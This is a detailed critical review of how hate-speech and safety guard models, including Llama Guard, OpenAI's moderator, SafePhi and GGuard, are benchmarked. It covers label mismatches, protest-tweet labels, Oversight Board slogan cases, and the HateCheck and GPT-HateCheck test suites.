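Machlovi and colleagues present a table of 16 texts with their dataset labels and each system's verdict. All 16 are labelled unsafe, so the table can show misses but not false alarms. Llama Guard passed 14 of the texts as safe, ShieldGemma 8, OpenAI's system 5 and SafePhi 2.

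Some of these are clear misses. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderator both passed a post whose writer doesn't trust women to commentate on American football. Llama Guard also passed a sentence from Stormfront that makes a degrading sexual claim about married Indian women. OpenAI's moderator did not flag a worse example elsewhere in the paper, a post that uses slurs for Black people, compares them to animals and advises readers to have a gun ready. Different thresholds or definitions don't excuse that miss, because no reasonable policy on hate would allow the post.

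Other items are hard to see as unsafe. One tweet, from Hate Offensive, mentions having eaten yellow snow as a child. Llama Guard, OpenAI and SafePhi all passed it, which counts as a miss for each. Another item, from HateXplain, says that a man received a traditional Muslim burial at sea. It may have been a sneer in its original thread, but nothing in the sentence is hostile. A third describes police firing tear gas while a crowd calls for peace. The first two are the only items counted as misses for SafePhi.

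The texts have also lost their punctuation, numerals and symbols, which leaves fragments such as "a th century leftover". In one case this may have reversed the meaning. The paper presents a Reddit comment about gay and trans people as a violent message that OpenAI failed to recognise. The comment begins with the letters "gt", which are probably what remains of the ">" sign that Reddit users put before a quotation. If so, the crude first half quotes somebody's complaint, and the second half tells the complainer to stay off the page and calls them pathetic, which would make the comment counter-speech. It still contains a slur, so it counts as unsafe under the merged labels, but Llama Guard and OpenAI were arguably right to pass it.

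The team picked these sixteen items to illustrate a point, so the items can't be used to calculate an error rate for the whole collection. They are still a reason to doubt that every mismatch is a failure to understand subtle language. Having people reread a random sample of mismatches without seeing either label would give an estimate of how many are such failures.

### Is machine-written text easier?

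The paper suggests that developers may have overfitted their moderators to text from language models, which follows predictable grammatical patterns. Its best evidence is that SafePhi, after fine-tuning on a tenth of GPT-HateCheck, matched the established moderators on the rest. The paper argues that if so little training is enough to do well, the other moderators' high scores may reflect similar training and little sophistication.

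That is possible, but GPT-HateCheck may simply be easy, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The first explanation also fits Llama Guard rather poorly. OpenAI did use synthetic sentences, but Meta trained the first version of Llama Guard on prompts from a human preference dataset.

The paper's other results fit its explanation less well. No moderator scored above 0.56 on OffensiveLang, a set of implicitly offensive text that Machlovi and colleagues also class as synthetic. People wrote HateCheck, yet Llama Guard and OpenAI reached 0.84 and 0.80 on it. HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck both consist of sentences built to be clear cases of a particular kind, so their correct labels are hardly in doubt, whereas posts collected from social media can be more ambiguous.

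Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) provide a more direct test in *SoftHateBench*. They started with posts from six human-labelled datasets, including HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, and used a language model to extract the hostile opinion in each. A second procedure restated each opinion as a calm argument about shared values such as public safety, producing 4,745 machine-written texts about 28 target groups. Hate speech classifiers, general-purpose language models and guard models all did substantially worse on these texts than on openly hostile ones.

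The machine-written text is harder for guards here. Part of the drop comes from the study's design, which kept only texts that passed an external safety filter. Guards with similar training will tend to pass them too. Su and colleagues call the texts "policy-compliant", so it is unclear whether a guard should flag them. Still, the result shows that guards do not always do well on machine-written text. How openly a text expresses hostility seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote it.

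### What SafePhi learned

SafePhi beats OpenAI by 12 points on the merged set, but it was trained to reproduce that set's labels. It scores only 0.52 on OLID, against 0.73 for OpenAI, and trails Llama Guard by 13 points on TweetEval's hate task. The paper puts SafePhi's average accuracy on outside test data at about 50%, no better than a coin toss. If SafePhi were generally better at recognising implied hostility, it should have kept some of its lead on that data.

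SafePhi matched Llama Guard on HateCheck with a score of 0.85, so it can recognise plain hostility in sentences unlike its training data. Beyond that, it seems to have learned the team's own boundary between safe and unsafe text from the merged set. Its failure on OLID is still a little surprising, because OLID and the merged set both treat offensive language as a violation. One possible reason is that 38% of SafePhi's safe examples came from GoEmotions, which includes plenty of anger, while most of its unsafe examples came from datasets full of slurs. A model trained on that mixture could easily learn to treat ordinary swearing as safe, whereas OLID counts it as offensive.

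Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found the same pattern with a much smaller language model, DistilBERT. They trained a separate copy on each of three hate speech datasets, and each copy reached a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on held-out texts from its own source. On HateCheck, the copy trained on Measuring Hate Speech scored 0.27 and the one trained on HateXplain scored 0.33, drops of around 50 points. Because the datasets differ in their definitions, annotators and texts all at once, the experiment can't isolate which difference causes the drops.

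A guard's agreement with human labels can also improve substantially without retraining. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on Social Bias Frames, and the model's own verdicts scored a macro F1 of 0.52. Classifying each text by comparing the model's internal representation of it with those of labelled examples raised the score to 0.70. The representations evidently captured many of the distinctions that mattered to the annotators, but the model's safe-or-unsafe output did not reflect them. This is more consistent with a different boundary between safe and unsafe text than with an inability to detect implied meaning.

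### GuardEval

The same group's next benchmark, GuardEval, is broader. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 sources with 106 fine-grained categories into 131,708 prompts and 47,291 chatbot responses, plus a test set of nearly 6,000 items. Less than a quarter of the prompts come from two hate speech collections, the earlier merged set, capped at 10,000 texts, and MetaHate, which pools dozens of older datasets. The other prompts include requests for medical misinformation, attempts to trick chatbots, and questions about everyday morality. An overall GuardEval score therefore mostly measures performance on content other than hateful text.

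The team harmonised existing labels instead of re-annotating the texts. They labelled a text unsafe if any source had labelled it unsafe. This cautious rule probably affects few items, since the sources overlap by only 0.23% on average. For conflicting or very ambiguous cases, the team took a majority vote among the original label, OpenAI's moderator and Llama Guard. Two of the systems under test therefore influenced some of the labels used to score them. This bias would raise their scores, so it can't explain why they are low, and the paper reports that most labels came directly from the human annotations.

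The translation of labels matters more. GuardEval labels as unsafe a request for a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence, which its source dataset had labelled "Needs Caution". Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderator and a guard from NVIDIA all classified the request as safe. GGuard, the team's own fine-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, flagged it, as it had been trained to do. Unlike the 2025 table, the new set of samples includes some safe prompts, among them a harmless request for a script to upload images with captions in the style of Donald Trump, which GGuard also flagged.

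On the test prompts, the paper reports macro F1 scores of 0.832 for GGuard, 0.641 for OpenAI, 0.614 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.278 for WildGuard, which is built on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. ShieldGemma's score, calculated from the reported differences, is 0.713, the highest of any outside system, but the paper sets ShieldGemma aside because it scored near zero when given several policies together.

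These scores may not be macro F1. In a more detailed table, GGuard's macro F1 on prompts is 0.776, while its F1 for the unsafe class alone is 0.828, much closer to the headline score. The paper's comparisons also imply that OpenAI's moderator scored about 0.09 on the responses in WildGuard's benchmark. A macro F1 that low would mean it was wrong on roughly nine responses in ten. It is far more believable that 0.09 is the F1 for the unsafe class, which would only mean that the moderator flagged very few of the harmful responses.

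If the headline scores are for the unsafe class, they should be compared with the score of a program that flags every prompt. GGuard's recall and accuracy imply that about 60% of the test prompts are unsafe, so this program would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.75. It would score higher than OpenAI, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. GGuard would still lead it by 8 points, compared with its 19-point lead over OpenAI.

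#### WildGuard's 0.278

WildGuard scores 0.889 on its own benchmark and 0.810 on NVIDIA's Nemo-Safety data, but only 0.278 on GuardEval. Machlovi and colleagues attribute the GuardEval score to tuning the model too closely to one domain, though it is too low for that explanation. If the score is an F1 for the unsafe class, WildGuard caught only about one unsafe prompt in six. If it is a macro F1, WildGuard did slightly worse than a program that labels every prompt safe (0.29) and far worse than a coin toss (about 0.50).

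GuardEval also contains a lot of material that WildGuard handles well. About 12% of its prompts come from WildGuard's own dataset and another 13% from Nemo-Safety. WildGuard's scores on those two sources suggest that it caught about 85% of their unsafe prompts. If so, and if the test set has the same mix, it would have caught about a fifth of all the unsafe prompts, which is more than one in six, even without catching any from the other eleven sources.

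WildGuard's low score of 0.278 probably comes from the test set-up, such as an unsuitable prompt template or a mistake in reading the model's output. The team intended to run each guard with its recommended template, but found that models in these tests were sensitive to the template and its formatting. Whatever the cause, the score should not count as evidence about how WildGuard judges borderline text.

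#### Where GGuard goes wrong

GGuard does better than SafePhi outside its own benchmark, which may be because its training data is more varied. It scores 0.72 on OLID, compared with SafePhi's 0.52, and 0.87 on HateCheck. But MetaHate pools so many older datasets that GGuard may have trained on posts very similar to those in OLID. The paper's duplicate check compared only GuardEval's own training and test sets.

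GGuard also raises false alarms on about 31% of safe prompts. Raising its threshold to 0.95 cuts that rate to 8%, but the guard then misses 35% of unsafe prompts. Compared with texts about nonbinary people, the reference group, the false alarm rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for texts about Black or African people and about Muslims, and 36 to 38 points higher for texts about Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people. The average gap in miss rates was below 12 points. A guard can therefore score highest on a benchmark that rewards caution while often blocking harmless text about the groups that hate speech targets.

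### Newer models on posts written by people

Paschalides and colleagues ran the most useful recent comparison in autumn 2026, using four English datasets of human-written text. HateCheck consists of constructed test sentences. Dynamic contains texts that annotators wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech contain real posts. Each model received the dataset's definition of hate speech and classified each text as "hate" or "non-hate". The table gives macro F1 for five of the models.

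| Model | HateCheck | Dynamic | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| CoPE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Jev | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Decider | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna are prompted models from OpenAI. CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter guard model that takes a written policy as input. Jev and Decider are "structured decision models", which choose among a fixed set of answers and are cheap to run.

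People wrote all of these texts, yet GPT-6 Sol scores 29 points lower on Measuring Hate Speech than on HateCheck. It even does better on texts that people wrote to deceive a classifier than on ordinary comments. This is evidence against the idea that moderators struggle with human writing as such. The high scores are on datasets whose writers deliberately wrote either hateful or harmless texts and so knew which each one was. In the other two, crowd workers had to guess what a stranger meant, often without context, and a vote among about three of them decided the label.

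Decider's result on Measuring Hate Speech supports this. Decider has only 2 billion parameters and scores poorly on HateCheck, but its agreement with the crowd's labels is 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol's. Its training data may have included some of the dataset, a possibility Paschalides and colleagues could not rule out for any of the models. Whether or not it did, a high score on this dataset does not indicate greater skill at recognising hate.

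The study also reverses one of the choices behind the 2025 merged set by counting HateXplain's offensive posts as acceptable. As a result, only 31% of the test posts are violations, compared with 70% in the merged set, and the main type of error changes too. The 2025 paper mainly reports misses, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts but was right in only 49% of its flags. GPT-6 Sol caught 78% and was right in 64% of its flags. When the models had to separate hate, offensive and normal posts, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. Its macro F1 of 0.60 was lower than the 0.64 of a simple statistical model that counts words and letter sequences and was trained on HateXplain's own labels. Apparently, a model has to learn HateXplain's boundary between offensive and hateful from the labels, because it cannot work it out from general understanding.

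Paschalides and colleagues found that giving models a dataset's written definition did not consistently improve their agreement with its labels. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, agreement improved significantly in eight, worsened significantly in eight and did not clearly change in the other twelve. Adding the definition still changed between 3% and 28% of the decision models' individual verdicts. CoPE, which was trained to follow supplied policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

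The result has at least two possible explanations. The models may apply definitions badly, or the annotators may never have applied them closely. HateXplain's instructions to annotators are unpublished, so the study used the definition from an older dataset with the same three classes. Splitting a definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, helped in only 6 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. In one of those 6, a small model had labelled almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech as hate, and answering the questions separately removed 1,255 of its false positives. In 96% of those cases, the model still classified the comment as abusive but no longer as targeting people for their identity.

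Differences between current guards are at least as large as any of these effects. On the hate speech portion of *BELLS-O* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 85.0 in strict mode, compared with 71.2 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 42.2 for Llama Guard 4 and 3.0 for the smallest ShieldGemma. The margins of error are wide (33 to 52 for Llama Guard 4), but much smaller than the gap between Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's higher score is what the two policies would suggest, since only Qwen3Guard's covers insults in general.

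## Text about protest

Two of the ten datasets that Machlovi and colleagues merged consist of tweets about protests. Their labels were created for political science research, to record whether a tweet described forceful or peaceful action. A guard model has to decide instead whether the tweet itself is harmful.

### Labels made for measuring protests

In *A scalable machine learning approach...*, Anastasopoulos and Williams (2019) used tweets rather than newspapers to record protests, because newspapers cover violent protests far more than peaceful ones. They started with over 600 million location-tagged tweets from April 2014 to April 2015, which included the early Black Lives Matter protests and the Hong Kong democracy protests. They kept tweets from the times and places where Associated Press photographers had photographed protests. Undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley,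 then labelled about a tenth of these.

The labels combine two distinctions. An activity is forceful if it immediately inflicts physical damage on people or objects, which includes seizing them by force, and peaceful otherwise. It is collective if at least two people coordinate it, and individual otherwise. A tweet about a group destroying property counts as collective force, and one showing somebody burning their own Nike shoes in protest counts as individual force. A tweet supporting the Paris climate agreement counts as individual peace.

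Earlier versions of the work defined force much more broadly. In *Identifying violent protest activity with scalable machine learning* (2016), Anastasopoulos and Williams count a report of looting or of a police blockade as collective force, and they allow for actions that many people wouldn't call violent, such as marches along freeways. In *A Computational Framework for Multi-Modal Social Action Identification* (2017), force means exercising power against somebody's will, and the examples include unlawful gatherings and slander. All three versions report the same number of tweets in each category, so the students almost certainly did not relabel the tweets when the definition narrowed, and some "force" tweets may describe no physical damage.

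The main text of the 2019 article gives no figure for agreement among the students. The only indirect evidence is how well a simple classifier, which counts words and phrases, learned their labels. Its F1 was 0.75 for collective force but only 0.47 for individual force. The students may have applied the individual force label less consistently, but it was also the rarest of the four, with 351 examples, so the classifier had less to learn from.

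### Turning "force" into "unsafe"

Machlovi and colleagues labelled force tweets unsafe, citing the political scientists' definition of violent protest. Under this rule, 987 of the 2,822 tweets in the first protest set (35%) were unsafe. A second set uses the same framework for tweets with Occupy Wall Street hashtags, and 144 of its 2,270 tweets (6.3%) were unsafe. Much of the difference probably comes from how the tweets were chosen. The first set came from places where photographers were covering protests and from a night of violent protest in and around Oakland, while people could use an Occupy hashtag in any discussion of economic inequality.

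Another problem with the mapping is that a tweet could have several labels. The students gave at least one label to 2,596 tweets. Of these, 1,107 had a force label and 2,092 had a peace label, so 603 must have had both, which is more than half of the tweets with a force label.

The 2017 paper lists condemnation and expressions of empathy as individual peace, so a tweet can report collective force and also express individual peace. An invented example is "Heartbroken to see shops burning in Oakland tonight." Treating every tweet with a force label as unsafe would put tweets that condemn a riot in the same class as threats to start one.

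Some of these tweets may appear in the merged data under both labels, in which case a moderator that gives both copies the same verdict will get one wrong. The first protest set has 2,822 entries, more than the 2,596 tweets that had any label, and those entries are only the nine tenths that Machlovi and colleagues used for training. If they entered each tweet with both labels twice, once as safe and once as unsafe, they would have had 3,199 entries, and nine tenths of that is 2,879. This is close to the actual number, but only checking the data could confirm the explanation.

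Even without duplicates, a guard could score badly here while working as intended. If only one in five of the 987 force tweets threatened or encouraged violence, and a guard flagged exactly those, it would match 72% of the labels and have a macro F1 of 0.58. On the Occupy set, a guard that flagged nothing would match 94% of the labels but have a macro F1 of 0.48. These effects matter for claims about protest text, but they can explain little of the moderators' overall scores because the two sets make up only about 2% of the merged training data.

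### The tear gas and the future officer

One tweet from the first set reports that more tear gas has been fired in Admiralty, a district of Hong Kong, while the crowd shouts for peace and harmony. The tweet is labeled unsafe in the merged data. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did not flag it, but OpenAI's moderator did, and so did SafePhi, which had been trained on labels of this kind.

"Force" is a sensible label for measuring protests, because police used tear gas on a crowd and Anastasopoulos and Williams count tactics on both sides, including what they call "non-lethal pacification". In their classifier, "tear gas" and "riot police" were strong signs of collective force in the Hong Kong tweets. But the tweet's writer doesn't threaten anyone or endorse any use of force, and the crowd is calling for peace. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were right to pass the tweet, but the benchmark counts both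 verdicts as misses.

OpenAI's flag counts as correct, and it may be correct under OpenAI's own policy, whose violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. Police firing tear gas at a crowd arguably fits that description. A developer who wants to block only threats and incitement would still consider the flag a false alarm.

The other tweet, from somebody who expects to become an officer, warns people not to throw things at them or they will have to face the writer one by one. All four systems agreed with the label and flagged it. The tweet may be bravado, but it is a conditional threat of violence, so it is reasonable for a cautious system to flag it.

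The 2019 definition of force fits this tweet much less well than it fits the tweet about tear gas, because a threat to damage something later does not immediately inflict damage. The broader 2017 definition fits better. So the systems and the label agree on the officer tweet, but probably for different reasons, which can't be seen from a benchmark score.

### Reporting, threatening, praising and chanting

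A post about a protest can use violent words in at least four ways. The table uses invented tweets and applies the 2019 definition strictly. The last column assumes a guard policy that prohibits threatening, encouraging or endorsing violence.

| What the writer does | Example | Protest label | Guard's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports violence | "Protesters have set a police van on fire." | Force | Safe |
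| Threatens violence | "If the police come back, we'll burn their vans." | Peace | Unsafe |
| Praises violence | "Respect to whoever burned that van." | Force | Unsafe |
| Chants a slogan | "Death to the dictator!" | Peace | Depends on its meaning |

Labeling text about force as unsafe and text about peace as safe mislabels the report and, on this strict reading, the threat as well. The rule therefore produces both kinds of error, marking safe text as unsafe and unsafe text as safe.

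Guard policies differ mainly in how they treat praise for violence. The 2023 Llama Guard policy covers statements that encourage violence or could help people plan it, so it is somewhat unclear whether praising an arsonist is a violation. Llama Guard 4 mostly resolves this, because its category for violent crimes also covers endorsing them. Google's guideline for ShieldGemma mentions physical threats under harassment. None of these policies prohibits simply reporting that something violent happened.

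Neither police officers nor dictators are a protected group under the definitions of hate, so a guard that checks only for hate should pass all four tweets, including the threat.

### How human reviewers judged two slogans

Slogans are the hardest of these cases because the same words can be a threat or a figure of speech, depending on where they are used. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has explained at length how its members judged two slogans.

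#### "Marg bar Khamenei"

In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in which his beard forms a fist that grips a blindfolded woman. The Farsi caption reads "marg bar" Khamenei and his government. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with". A moderator removed the post for inciting violence, and the penalties included a seven-day ban on creating new posts.

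The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) explains that the moderator had followed instructions. Meta generally allowed "death to" statements as exaggeration, but its internal guidance required moderators to remove them if the target was a "high-risk person", whatever the context. The confidential list of such people included heads of state. When the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post because of its public interest but maintained that it broke the rules.

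The Oversight Board decided that the post had never broken Meta's rules. Linguists confirmed that the slogan was common political rhetoric in Iran, and the rest of the post criticised the government's treatment of women. The Board also considered how likely violence was, given that the target was a ruler who used the power of the state to suppress dissent. Meta had judged the risk to be low.

The same reasoning can lead to the opposite result for nearly identical words. The Board considered "marg bar Salman Rushdie" much more dangerous, because a religious edict calls for the novelist's death and an attacker had recently tried to kill him. It also said Meta should quickly remove English "death to" statements about politicians during events like the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Politicians were clearly at risk then, and English speakers are less likely to take the phrase as rhetoric.

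Meta and the Board agreed on what the writer meant but disagreed about whether policy should allow moderators to take it into account. Meta argued that it needed "bright-line" rules to handle large numbers of posts, even if these sometimes removed harmless speech. The Board replied that no universal rule for such slogans could work. Meta itself had temporarily allowed this slogan three times, during protests in 2019 and 2021 and around the 2021 election, so an annotator's correct answer under Meta's rules would have depended on the date.

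In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, Meta accepts that the slogan was integral to political speech during the protests and unlikely to cause physical harm by itself, but adds that it is hard for a company to know what a writer intends. This is even harder for a guard that receives only the caption, without the cartoon or any information about events in Iran.

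#### "From the River to the Sea"

Board members disagreed about the second slogan, "From the River to the Sea." The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. Some people use it to call for Palestinian rights and self-determination, while others use it to call for the destruction of Israel, which is how many Jewish people hear it. Hamas included the phrase in its 2017 charter.

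The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) concerns three pieces of Facebook content from November 2023: a comment with hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag, an image of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, and a statement of solidarity with Palestinians of several faiths. Meta had left all three up, and every member of the Board agreed that none broke Meta's rules.

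They disagreed about what to do when a post contains the phrase and little else. The majority held that a phrase with several meanings is not a violation by itself, and that Meta should not use it as a trigger for review. The minority thought that the attacks of 7 October 2023 had changed the context, and that Meta should therefore presume the phrase glorifies Hamas and remove it unless the post clearly shows otherwise.

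If the Board members had been annotators, they would have agreed on the labels for all three items. If the dataset had also included a post consisting only of the phrase, the majority would have labeled it acceptable and the minority would have labeled it a violation. Annotators can therefore agree on every label while disagreeing about the rule. The disagreement appears only when the text gives no further clues, as in the short posts without context that are common in hate speech datasets.

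Researchers working for the Board found about 82,000 English uses of the phrase on Facebook in the months after the attacks, compared with 1,400 in the previous six months. They found no posts that explicitly supported the attacks or called for the death of Jewish people, but their tool excluded anything Meta had already removed, so it would have missed many of the worst examples. Meta's staff reviewed posts with the phrase as a hashtag and found only a handful of violations, all for reasons other than the phrase. That supports the majority's view that the phrase is a poor signal of a violation, but it does not address the minority's concern about how ambiguous posts affect readers.

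### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests provide only indirect evidence about how well moderators handle protest posts. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) selected Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, including 20 that are sensitive in China. They ran it through OpenAI's moderation endpoint and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it, checking again every two weeks. Rates of flagging or refusal ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, but an article about a war could still fit OpenAI's category for depictions of violence. No human annotators labelled the individual texts, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Encyclopedia articles also contain few of the threats, jokes and chants that make protest posts difficult to moderate.

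The audit shows that a system's treatment of political text can change without notice. GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September.

*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that receive their policy in the prompt, comes closer to the Board's problem. One scenario behind its test conversations is deciding whether a post criticising a government is political speech or incitement to violence. But there are many other scenarios, so a guard's overall score would be a poor measure of how well it makes this decision.

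A more detailed policy may reduce false alarms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read both text and images on posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, every model flagged fewer posts with detailed rules than with short descriptions of each label, which brought the rates closer to those of human annotators. The models and the annotators may still have flagged different posts. For example, a guard could flag as many "death to" posts as the Board would, but remove the one about Khamenei and allow the one about Rushdie.

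## Experiments with constructed sentences

The slogans about Khamenei and Rushdie differ only in the name, so a guard that treats them differently must be reacting to it. Real posts seldom come in such pairs. In a social media dataset, posts about Muslims may contain more swearing than posts about women, or come from a nastier website, and either could explain a difference in error rates. Such differences may partly explain GGuard's uneven false alarm rates. Researchers therefore also write their own sentences, changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed.

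### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) began *HateCheck* by asking 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate what moderation systems get wrong. They used the interviews and earlier research to design 29 functional tests, each a group of short English sentences that checks one ability. Eighteen tests each contain a particular kind of hate, such as threats, slurs or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles hate, including counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negations such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The team kept each harmless sentence as close as possible to a hateful one, for example pairing "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

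Five trained annotators labelled each sentence as hateful or not, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. For 99.4% of the 3,901 sentences, at least four of the five annotators chose the label the team had intended. The team dropped the other 22 sentences and everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728. It had already left out types of text that people disagree on, such as humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values.

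The high agreement is therefore partly a result of selection. It makes the set useful for finding model errors, but not for showing how a moderator treats contested text. Differences in policy can still produce mismatches. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group, so a moderator that flags it as a threat is marked wrong even though it followed its own policy.

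The first systems tested did badly. Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.5 on its score for identity attacks, was right on 90% of the hateful sentences but only 48% of the harmless ones. It was right on just 5 of the 133 negations. The two classifiers that the team trained from BERT, an older language model, were right on 63% and 60% of all sentences. Both did worse than a program that flagged everything, which would have scored 69% because that is the share of sentences that are hateful. One of the two classifiers was right on 35% of the template sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups.

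Those scores date from the winter of 2020–21. Recent models such as GPT-6 Sol get nearly all of the sentences right, but GPT-6 Sol does much worse on ordinary comments. Röttger and colleagues warned that a good result only rules out the weaknesses the tests cover.

### GPT-HateCheck

HateCheck's sentences are short and rather stiff. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write more natural ones, generating 40 messages for each combination of group and functional test, excluding the five spelling tests. A second model then checked whether each message fitted its test. For a negated hateful statement, it first checked that the message contained a negation, then removed the negation and checked that the rest was hateful. This filter reduced the set from 5,874 messages to 4,731.

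The labels are less reliable than HateCheck's. People checked only the 951 messages, before filtering, that were about trans people or about no protected group. Three crowd workers rated each message from 1 to 5 for hatefulness, and the team counted an average above 3 as hateful. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, and the crowd's label matched the intended one for 93% of the messages that remained after filtering. A model that agreed perfectly with the crowd would therefore be marked wrong on about 7% of those messages.

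Some of the labels in GPT-HateCheck look plainly wrong. One message calls for the eradication of heterosexuals but is labelled non-hateful because its target is treated as an unprotected group, although HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation. The test for reclaimed slurs includes a message from somebody who loves being a proud trans individual, which contains no slur. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 struggled to write messages with reclaimed slurs or with innocent words that look like slurs. Llama Guard's high score on GPT-HateCheck is therefore poor evidence that it can classify either kind of message correctly.

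Jin and colleagues also ran HateBERT, a classifier based on BERT, on both sets. It did worse on GPT-HateCheck's machine-written messages in 10 of the 13 tests for hate, and worse on HateCheck in 7 of the 11 tests for harmless text. This is probably because HateBERT gave the machine-written messages lower hate scores whatever their label. Its average score for harmless text was 0.36 on GPT-HateCheck and 0.63 on HateCheck. The hateful messages it missed were mostly stereotypes without slurs or swearing, such as the claim that women should look for a husband instead of an education.

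### A million sentences and seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used far more sentences and groups, but no human labels. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and makes a hostile claim, such as that the group is a plague on society. It then either stops or adds one of 70 incitements, which range from a vague call to act to a call for extermination. The number of combinations is

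$$2 \times 125 \times 54 \times 71 = 958{,}500$$

where 71 is the 70 incitements plus the option of none. (The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but only 54 fit its total.) Fasching and Lelkes added 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones as controls, for a total of over 1.3 million.

Of every 71 hateful sentences, 70 contain an incitement, and 45 end with a strong incitement or a specific call to action, such as burning down a building. The averages therefore mostly describe how systems treat open incitement. Many of the sentences are borderline because of the group they target. The list of groups includes Jews, Muslims and gay people, but also rich people, college students, anti-vaxxers, racists and Nazis, and it includes slurs as well as neutral names.

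The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, Perspective API and four prompted models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The prompt contained no definition of hate speech. The models had to answer T if the text needed flagging or F if it was safe, then give a rating from 1 to 10.

Mistral's endpoint had the highest average score for the hateful sentences, 0.943, and Perspective had the lowest, 0.514. Mistral Large averaged 0.797, GPT-4o averaged 0.569, and the other three systems averaged between 0.583 and 0.714. The gaps between systems were often as wide for a single group. The table gives each system's average scores for two groups, using the same sentences for every system.

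| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Fasching and Lelkes conclude that a platform's choice of system largely determines what its users may say, and that some groups get much less protection than others. But differences in policy could also explain the scores in the table. OpenAI's endpoint scores the sentences about Christians 0.40 higher than the ones about "woke people", while no other system in the table has a gap above 0.13. OpenAI's hate category covers religion but not political outlook, so if Fasching and Lelkes used only the hate score, the gap follows from OpenAI's policy.

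The same explanation fits the average scores for whole categories of groups. Across all systems, scores were highest for sexual orientation (0.822) and race (0.786) and lowest for education (0.557) and interest groups such as conservationists (0.500), which few hate policies protect. But that explanation can't account for differences between systems on groups that every policy covers. For sentences about Asians, Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.999 and Perspective averaged 0.627.

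Some of those differences may come from the scales. The endpoints return a model's confidence that a text is a violation, Perspective returns a toxicity score, and the prompted models rated severity. The severity scores have interquartile ranges of 0.111, 0.333 and 0.444, all multiples of one ninth, so Fasching and Lelkes probably subtracted 1 from each rating and divided by 9. If so, GPT-4o's average of 0.569 corresponds to a rating of about 6, on a scale where 5 means moderate hate speech and 10 means extreme. That rating isn't clearly a milder judgment than an endpoint's 90% confidence that the sentences break a rule.

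### Where the systems draw the line

A filter acts on flags, so Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which each system starts to flag text. They did this for every system except Perspective, which returns no flags. Their method was logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between a score $s$ and the chance of a flag:

$$P(\text{flag}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

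The decision boundary, $-a/b$, is the score at which a sentence has a 50% chance of being flagged. Suppose that $b$ is 20 for two groups, while $a$ is −8 for the first and −12 for the second. The boundaries are then 0.4 and 0.6. A sentence with a score of 0.5 has an 88% chance of being flagged if it concerns the first group and 12% if it concerns the second.

The two endpoints behaved as if they had fixed cut-offs, at 0.629 for Mistral and about 0.40 for OpenAI. With these it is possible to work out roughly what the averages mean in practice. No score can exceed 1, so Mistral's endpoint can only average 0.943 if at least 85% of the sentences score above 0.629:

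$$\frac{0.943 - 0.629}{1 - 0.629} = 0.85$$

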